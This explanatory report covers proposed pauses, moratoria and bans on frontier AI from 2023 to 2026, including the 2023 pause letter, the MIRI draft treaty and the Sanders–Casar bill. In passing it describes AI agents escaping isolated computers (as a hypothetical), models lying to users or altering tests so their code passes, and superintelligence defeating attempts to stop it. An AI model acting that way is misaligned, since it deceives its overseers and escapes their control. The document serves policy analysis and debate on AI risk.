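# Pauses, moratoria and bans on frontier AI, and whether they assume AI is a successor to humanity

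## What a halt is, and what it means for one to presuppose a successor

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some AI developers have proposed stopping development of the most capable AI systems, either temporarily or permanently. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models in large data centres. Some proposals concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

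Defenders of a halt on frontier AI often describe advanced AI as a new kind of agent that could take humanity's place. Some critics reject both that description and the halt. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They regard it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. But governments also stop technologies for reasons unrelated to rivals to humanity. For example, a drug regulator withdraws a medicine that damages the liver, and an aviation authority grounds an aircraft after a crash. Whether a halt on frontier AI could rest on similar grounds depends on what it would stop and why.

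### Kinds of halt

A **halt** is any measure that stops the development, release or use of a technology. A **pause** is a halt that ends on a stated date or when a stated task is finished, as when a town closes a bridge for two weeks to repair it. A **moratorium** lasts until stated conditions hold or until someone with the authority lifts it. For example, a government might close a cod fishery until the stock recovers. A **ban** is a legal prohibition that is permanent unless the law names conditions for lifting it. Many countries, for example, ban asbestos in new buildings.

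Product regulation has its own terms. A **recall** or withdrawal removes a product already on the market because of a defect or harm, as when a carmaker calls in cars whose airbags fail. **Premarket approval** requires a maker to show a regulator that a product is safe and works before selling it, as with new medicines. A **clinical hold** applies earlier, at the trial stage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *IND Application Procedures* defines it as an order to the sponsor, usually the company behind the drug, to delay a proposed study or suspend one under way. The FDA might issue one after several volunteers fall ill.

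Proposals for AI do not always fit one category. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on the most advanced systems below it, and a requirement for federal approval before anyone deploys such systems after the pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Other proposers want the means to halt but leave the decision for later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary.

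In US politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a freeze on state laws that regulate AI, which is a separate subject from a halt to AI itself. Sanders used "moratorium" in yet another sense in a bill before the U.S. Senate (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress legislates to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

### Three premises

The **successor premise** holds that advanced AI would be a new kind of agent, or even a species, that could displace humans. In *Stop!*, the technology investor Ralston (2026) argues for it by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He says that humans dominate the planet through superior knowledge and intelligence, that nobody fears a chimpanzee takeover, and that by building something cleverer than ourselves we would be choosing to put ourselves in the chimpanzees' position. AI could also displace humans without a revolt,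 if humans handed it power. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, describes a debate about "Handoverism", which means handing power to very powerful AI systems and which critics accuse Anthropic of planning. On the successor premise, good behaviour in tests is only limited reassurance, because even systems that always obeyed humans could displace them.

The **loss-of-control premise** makes the weaker claim that people could become unable to correct or stop an AI system that pursues goals. The system need not be a species, want to dominate or have an inner life. A computer worm that copies itself faster than administrators can delete it is out of control in a small way, but nobody regards it as a successor to humanity. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used this premise in an essay of 30 November 2026. They wrote that even if AI is perfectly aligned,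 meaning that its goals match what people want of it, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*, 2026). Ralston uses the premise alongside his chimpanzee argument, saying that systems that act at great speed and multiply into millions of copies could overwhelm any response. Many texts mix premises in this way, so whole documents, or whole people, rarely fit into one camp.

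The **product premise**, the most modest of the premises, is that AI is an artefact or an industrial process whose makers and users answer for the harm it does. That harm can still be very large. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) attribute most large-scale risks from advanced AI to increasingly capable tools. These risks include cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance and economic disruption from rapid automation. They expect humanity to survive these, and reserve the word "irreversible" for systems that stop being passive tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently.

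Even the weak premise that AI is a product can support a severe measure. Asbestos is a product, and governments have banned it outright. But the premise creates a presumption that the usual remedies, such as repair, liability and recall, are available, so anyone who wants more has to show why those would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that society "can and must" regulate new uses of AI where the consequences are serious.

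### Where a premise enters a proposal

A premise can appear in a proposal's wording, in the reasons its authors give, or in its design. Some of these are stronger evidence than others that the proposal presupposes the premise.

A proposal's wording is the weakest evidence that it presupposes a successor. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) includes the question of whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This expresses the successor premise plainly, but the requested pause would be the same without it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, concerns a far stronger measure but uses the phrase "machines humans cannot control", which describes a loss of control rather than a successor.

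The reasons given for a halt matter more, because they are what its proposers think justifies it. Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide halt chiefly because they fear misaligned AI and a takeover, and they add that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

A halt's design is the hardest place to find a premise, but also the most revealing. A rule that counts chips or computing operations looks neutral, and an official could apply it without any opinion about humanity's future. But one definition of the forbidden system in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* depends on whether the system could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", so a fear of takeover is part of the rule itself. Duration matters too, because a permanent ban with no conditions for lifting it makes little sense to someone who thinks engineers could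 make the technology safe with enough testing.

### The removal test

We can test whether a proposal presupposes a successor by removing the successor premise and asking whether the other reasons still justify (a) some halt, and (b) a halt of the proposed scope and length.

Removing the successor premise also means removing anything that depends on it, including numbers. For example, a proposer might argue for a halt from a ten per cent chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to keep them from building competitors, or people might die as a side effect of systems that optimise for something else. Any part of the estimate that depends on AI systems being rivals must be removed with the premise. The part that comes from side effects may stay, because it assumes only a powerful process that nobody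 can stop. Any reason about control can be tested by describing the system as runaway machinery and seeing whether the reason still works.

The test applies to a proposal's justification. It cannot settle whether AI might displace humanity or show what a signatory privately believes. A proposal that fails the test may still be right, but its defenders must first establish the claim about successors that it assumes.

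#### Example: a six-month halt

An imaginary government orders every developer to stop training models above a certain size for six months. It gives three reasons:

- A future model could become a rival to humanity.
- In two recent tests, AI agents broke out of the isolated computers that were supposed to contain them, and engineers need about four months to rebuild the isolation.
- A model already on sale explains to unskilled users how to break into hospital networks.

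If we remove the reference to a rival to humanity, the escapes still justify a halt, so the answer to (a) is yes. They justify stopping the tests and training runs in which agents can act on other computers, until the new isolation passes an inspection. They do not obviously justify stopping a company that trains a translation model of the same size, and they do not explain the last two months of the halt. The hospital problem is in a product already in use, which a halt on training would leave on sale, so the remedy is to repair or withdraw that product. As it stands, the order fails on (b) because it is too wide and too long, and does not cover the one model that is doing harm.

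The government could justify some of the halt's breadth without treating AI as a rival to humanity. It might show that inspectors cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, and that a crude limit on size is the only rule they can enforce. People who consider AI an ordinary technology could accept this administrative reason if the facts support it.

If the halt is permanent and worldwide, the escapes and the hospital problem no longer justify it, because engineers can fix both. The government must either bring back the idea of AI as a rival or make a much stronger claim about control, that an escape by a far more capable system could never be undone. This claim about control doesn't depend on treating AI as a species, so a very large halt can pass the removal test if its defenders can show that correction after the fact would come too late.

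### Five questions for comparing halts

We can compare halts in different fields by asking what each one stops, what triggers it, who must prove what, how it ends and who enforces it. The clinical hold is clearly defined on these points, but proposals for AI vary widely on all of them.

Halts differ in what they stop. The FDA may put a hold on all the studies under one application or only some. An AI halt can apply to training, release, use or the supply of hardware. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), Nautilus interviewed researchers who propose a "hardwired pause", which would end the production of chips that can train new frontier models but allow chips that only run existing ones.

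When a halt applies to training, drafters usually set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers estimate it for a typical language model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of word fragments it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would ban training the example model. The pause in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10²⁵, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so it would not cover this model.

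DeepSeek-R1 falls into the same gap, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the parameters so anyone can run and alter a copy. A halt on releasing such a model has to come before publication, since nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

An AI halt could be triggered by an accident, a failed safety test, a compute threshold or just a forecast. In drug trials, doubt about safety is enough. According to *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older FDA handbook page, the agency's drug centre imposes a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can proceed without unreasonable risk to patients.

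A hold puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, who must deal with the problem before the order is lifted. Under the opposite arrangement, the authority must demonstrate harm before it can stop anything, so the maker carries on when there is doubt. When nobody can yet measure a technology's risks well, who bears the burden of proof may by itself decide the outcome.

A halt can end on a set date, or when a task is finished, a new law is passed or scientists reach a consensus. The end of the hardwired pause would depend partly on technical progress. Two of its proponents write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

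Halts differ in who enforces them. The FDA enforces its own holds. *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, in Business Standard, reported that Anthropic chose in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nobody outside the company could have enforced that delay. The Sanders and Casar bill relies on a new federal department for enforcement, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

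### Main proposals, March 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **October 2025:** signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
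- **November 2025:** Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, publish a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence.
- **25 March 2026:** Sanders introduces his moratorium on new data centres in the U.S. Senate.
- **July 2026:** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).
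- **28 July 2026:** more than 1,200 employees of AI companies sign "Pacing the Frontier", the statement that Nolan describes.
- **September 2026:** the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for regulation to slow the training of new models, as Nautilus recounts.
- **23 and 24 September 2026:** Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate and the House, according to The Standard.
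- **Early October 2026:** more than two dozen researchers propose the hardwired pause, for about ten years.
- **18 November 2026:** Ralston publishes his plea to everyone building frontier AI to stop.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for government power to halt development temporarily, though he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that Common Dreams quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
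- **30 November 2026:** Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human capabilities.

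## The 2023 pause letter and why people signed it

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable model then on the market. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak.

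### What the institute asked for

The institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. Other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue, so OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4.

The drafters did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, raised this problem in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered in its FAQs that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no figure for that threshold.

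During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone, but here the phrase puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as a clinical hold puts it on the sponsor of a drug trial.

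A footnote to the letter supports its demand for safety beyond a reasonable doubt with a much looser standard from the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Under those principles, AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A family car meets that standard even though people die in cars every day, but it is hard to see how any car could be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

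During the pause, researchers would make existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Developers would help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, watermark synthetic media, audit and certify AI systems, and establish liability for harm caused by AI. The drafters also wanted public money for safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

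The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not specify how long the moratorium would last or what would end it. The voluntary pause also had no end date, only a minimum length. The institute conceded in its FAQs that the coordination it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the letter would help build the political will for it.

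### Digital minds and black-box models

The letter's four questions are whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilisation. These questions, like the rest of the letter, draw on all three premises.

| Premise | Where it appears in the letter |
|---|---|
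| Successor | "powerful digital minds"; nonhuman minds that might "replace us"; a possible "profound change in the history of life on Earth" |
| Loss of control | "loss of control of our civilization"; systems that even their creators cannot "understand, predict, or reliably control" |
| Product | propaganda; the automation of jobs; watermarks; audits and certification; liability |

The letter's question about jobs could be read in two ways. An employer who replaces clerks with software has bought a tool and is responsible for that choice. But the letter asks about automating "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", which is closer to a world in which humans have no role left.

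The drafters use most of their successor language to describe the danger and almost none in their remedies. Liability, for example, requires a person or company that can pay, and certification requires something an inspector can test against a standard. The drafters propose nothing that would be useful only against a rival species. Their terms also change, from "digital minds" in the first paragraph to "unpredictable black-box models" later in the letter.

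### Why early signatories signed

People could sign such a mixed text for very different reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. People without time for an interview could fill in a questionnaire. The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

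Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

They signed because they wanted people to pay attention. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates expected its well-known signatories to give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

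Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Vardi declined to say whether doomsday was coming and wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger". The contributors worried about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some objected to how developers worked. Winfield called it "bad engineering" and asked what would happen if railway companies moved fast and broke things. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it.

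Some contributors had graver fears. James Koppel, who works on software quality, thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He considered even a one per cent chance that powerful AI would wipe out humanity reason enough not to build it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, worried that the usual way of developing software, which is to release it, see what goes wrong and revise it, might fail because there might be "one shot at getting something right". Rosman's argument is about whether mistakes can be corrected, so it would apply equally to a machine with no mind.

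Contributors who doubted doomsday sometimes still considered strict measures. Vardi, for example, was one of three who mentioned regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The study has serious limits, most of which Struckman and Kupiec admit. They wrote it for a university course, without peer review. They describe their sample as exceptionally small and biased, because it includes only signatories who chose to reply. About three quarters of their emails led to no contribution, and signatories who feared extinction may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest. The questionnaire had no question about extinction, so the "large majority" depends on how the students interpreted the interviews and written comments. They also put the number of signatures at over 50,000, far above the institute's count.

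Even so, the study is good evidence that AI researchers could sign the letter without believing that AI is a successor to humanity. It is weaker evidence that their reasons justify a pause, because many signed for publicity. One of them, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, said he did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing.

The letter's best-known signers also differed in how they saw AI. In the Future of Life Institute's press release *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to a fleet of highly intelligent aliens on its way to Earth, except that these aliens were coming from our own laboratories. Wozniak feared that AI would cause terrible harm and that bad actors would turn it into a weapon, and he asked for rules that hold "human beings responsible". Harari's statement depends on the successor premise,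 and Wozniak's on the product premise.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The drafters' first source for the claim that AI poses profound risks was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic Parrots" had warned about the harms of ever larger language models. The four did not welcome the citation, and DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March.

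The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. They objected mainly to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", which they called imaginary. They argued that such language leads people to trust a chatbot's output uncritically and to blame the wrong party when it does harm. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", which is the product premise. If a chatbot's output falsely accuses a real person of a crime, for example, talk of a mind directs attention to the chatbot instead of the company that trained and sold it.

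They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. It would also give a say to the people most affected, such as the workers who filter disturbing outputs and the artists whose work companies take. They did not ask for a pause, and they rejected the idea that society can choose only how fast AI develops. They argued that companies had chosen this path for profit and that regulation could change it. This objection would apply to a pause however it was worded, because a pause changes the speed of development but may not change its direction.

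The Stochastic Parrots statement on the pause letter went too far in claiming that the letter addresses none of the ongoing harms from AI. One harm it lists is the spread of synthetic media, which the letter covers in its question about propaganda and its demand for watermarks. The charge is fair for the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, which the letter doesn't mention.

Other critics also preferred product regulation. VentureBeat reported that Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and ethics at the Hertie School in Berlin, saw no need to slow AI arbitrarily. She wrote that "we need AI products to be safe", through good practice, regulation and audits. Kapoor and Narayanan, who later made a wider case against general halts, also accused the institute of spreading hype.

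The institute published its FAQs on the same day as the four authors' reply. It agreed that discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power were serious harms, and said work on them did not compete with work on larger dangers. To people who thought human-level AI was hype, it answered that malicious users could still do harm with AI and that AI could still mislead consumers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, had signed on roughly these grounds. He told his critics that he still considered language models shallow and far from human-level intelligence, "but they can still do real damage".

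Some critics suspected a commercial motive behind the letter because Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI and later left it on poor terms. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, denied this in a Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter.

### Taking the successor out

Bender came close to applying the removal test to the letter's wording. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that she agreed the laboratories were in an out-of-control race, but denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was building one. If we replace "minds" with "models" in the letter, its complaint about the race and its request stay the same.

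The reasons are harder to judge. Propaganda and other present harms support the case for watermarks, liability and audits, but give little direct support to a halt on training larger models, because people can cause these harms with models that the pause would leave in use. The institute's FAQs give three examples: a drug-discovery model that researchers could repurpose to design biochemical weapons, a deception by GPT-4, and a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A pause would have stopped none of them, because none involved a model more powerful than GPT-4.

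The better reason for a halt is that developers cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do, and competition leaves them no time to find out. An authority might stop work on a new chemical plant for a similar reason. But this reason could justify halting only the release of models, since a model that never leaves the laboratory cannot flood the internet with propaganda.

A defender of the letter needs further reasons to justify stopping training as well. A finished model might leak, competition might push its maker to release it too early, or it might escape its developers' control during training. The drafters mention all three, and none requires AI to be a rival to humanity. The answer to (a) is yes, because some halt on training can be justified without that assumption.

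The remaining reasons could justify a six-month pause at a handful of companies because it is a limited measure, although the drafters never explained why they chose six months or estimated how long the safety protocols would take to write. The government moratorium could last for years, particularly if it ended only when systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Unpredictable models and a hasty industry are not enough to justify one that long. Its defenders would need to show that developers might not get a second chance, as Rosman feared.

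The pause's design does not depend on AI being a successor to humanity either. Its only criterion is how powerful a model is, and it has no takeover clause like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. Its six-month length also suits an engineering problem better than a rival species. If larger models were going to displace humans, the delay would help only if the protocols written in that time could prevent it.

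The main weakness in the pause's design was its threshold. The software engineering researcher Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI and give its competitors time to catch up. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This dispute over competition would be the same for any other industrial product.

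### What became of the request

The pause never happened, and Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* noted at the end of May 2023 that there was still no moratorium. By then many industry leaders who had not signed the pause letter had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). These leaders were willing to endorse the fear of extinction in a statement that did not ask for a halt. Vardi and others had signed the pause letter to support a halt, although they did not share that fear.

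When the six months ended in September, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that AI companies acknowledged that a pause might be needed but would not say when or how it might happen. Marcus wrote that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Bengio was more hopeful and praised governments for their openness to dialogue. The US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law.

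By this time the institute was asking for something closer to drug regulation. It wanted companies to register large concentrations of computing power, and to prove that powerful systems were "safe, secure, and ethical" to get a licence to deploy them. Such premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the developer without a general halt. In October 2023 the institute repeated the call for licensing in a joint letter with Encode Justice, an advocacy group.

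The idea of a pause also became a movement. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group Pause AI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023, with a name inspired by the letter, and the institute is now its largest single funder. In 2025 the institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, in a statement that had 134,015 signatures by 2026, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter.

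OpenAI, the company the GPT-4 threshold would have affected most, slowed the development and release of new models in August 2026, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It did so because of its own security and alignment concerns, more than three years after the institute had asked it to stop.

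## The case for a ban on the ground that AI could displace humanity

One week after the pause letter, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote that researchers had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

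Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued the case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, called for a prohibition in two essays in 2026. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues details what such a prohibition might involve.

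### The argument

These writers differ in emphasis, but their reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose.
2. A superintelligent system that pursued such goals could disempower humanity.
3. People could not repair the error afterwards.
4. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, and developers are not on course to find out before they build one.
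5. No benefit justifies a substantial risk of that outcome.
6. So nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to align it.

The claim about goals rests on how developers make AI. An automated process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Miotti (2026) says in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that engineers "grow" AI systems, and he cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that we understand maybe three per cent of what happens inside them.

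Scher and colleagues also point to models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass tests might learn to alter the tests. Such cases show that training can produce behaviour its developers didn't want. They are weaker evidence that a model has the kind of goals a takeover would probably require, which are lasting goals it would pursue in many different situations. Scher and colleagues do point out that AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals, as their growing success at long tasks shows.

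The claim about disempowerment is partly true by definition. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", so a system that could not do this would not be superintelligent. The open question is whether anyone can build such a system, and how soon. Scher and colleagues expect recursive self-improvement to speed up AI development. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

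The case for a ban depends most on the claim that the error would be irreparable. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the other aircraft. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could learn from a failed superintelligence in this way, because everyone would be dead. Practice on weaker systems might not help enough. Scher and colleagues think that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure.

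Scher and colleagues support the claim that developers will not solve alignment in time by pointing to easier problems that remain unsolved, such as reliably stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. Some companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak and that stronger ones may be dangerous. They accept that the plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. They admit that they do not fully defend their view of how hard alignment is.

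Yudkowsky thinks building superintelligence now would obviously end in catastrophe, but the case for a ban can rest on much lower odds. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, because regulators impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Neither figure measures the risk of takeover alone, because both could include other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a war.

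The argument that AI could displace humanity is an extreme version of the loss-of-control premise. It assumes that a superintelligent system might foresee attempts to stop it and defeat them, which sets it apart from an industrial accident such as a chemical leak. It does not require AI to be a new species. Calling AI a successor describes the result vividly but adds no further reason for a ban.

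### What Yudkowsky and Miotti propose

Yudkowsky would shut down all large computer clusters that train AI and cap the compute used in training. Governments would lower the cap as training became more efficient. He would make no exceptions for governments or armies. He might exempt systems trained only to solve problems in biology, if they did not learn from internet text or start to plan, but he would drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

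Yudkowsky would also have governments destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary, and accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduced much of his essay, and one reader replied that this position made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 per cent, as the reader thought experts usually did. The objection is reasonable, because a nuclear war could itself kill a large part of humanity. A ten per cent chance of extinction might justify halting AI for decades but not attacking a nuclear power.

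Yudkowsky also makes an argument that does not depend on takeover. Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* (2023) quotes him as saying that the whole field would be shut down tomorrow if it were held to the engineering standards for an ordinary bridge. Andrew Barto made a similar comparison when he explained why he had signed the pause letter. A regulator could use this argument to stop developers until they showed that their systems were safe, but it would not justify risking a war.

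Miotti's plan is less drastic. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. Miotti thinks they could monitor compliance because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and large data centres are visible from space. He wants governments to act soon, since better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

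Miotti argues that measures designed for dangerous products would fall short because superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives, whereas even nuclear weapons are tools that humans control. He considers the response to Anthropic's Mythos model inadequate for this reason. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. The US government then set up voluntary reviews of models before release and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Mythos and a reduced version of it, steps that resemble the way governments handle other dangerous products. In a second essay, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". On this view, the error would be irreparable, so the next accident might be one that nobody could learn from.

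Miotti argues that no country has an interest in letting anyone build something that could overpower every government. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same argument and recommends that the United Kingdom start with a ban at home. But governments share this interest only if they agree that nobody could control such a system, because a government that expected to control superintelligence would see a decisive advantage in having it first. The incentive to join the treaty therefore depends on the disputed claim that nobody knows how to align superintelligence.

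Miotti is also encouraged by nuclear nonproliferation, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived those four failures, but on Miotti's argument it might not survive one failure of a superintelligence treaty. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* mentions another difference, which is that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies develop most AI.

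### How the MIRI draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues modelled many of the fifteen articles in their draft on arms-control treaties. They describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the coalition's technical body. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

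The coalition would then limit training according to the compute used:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | No training, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Training only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

In the middle band, a developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, since developers could otherwise keep improving them.

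To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every country would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could reach the monitored band, but would find it hard to train a prohibited model.

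Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would check this by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning the declared work. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

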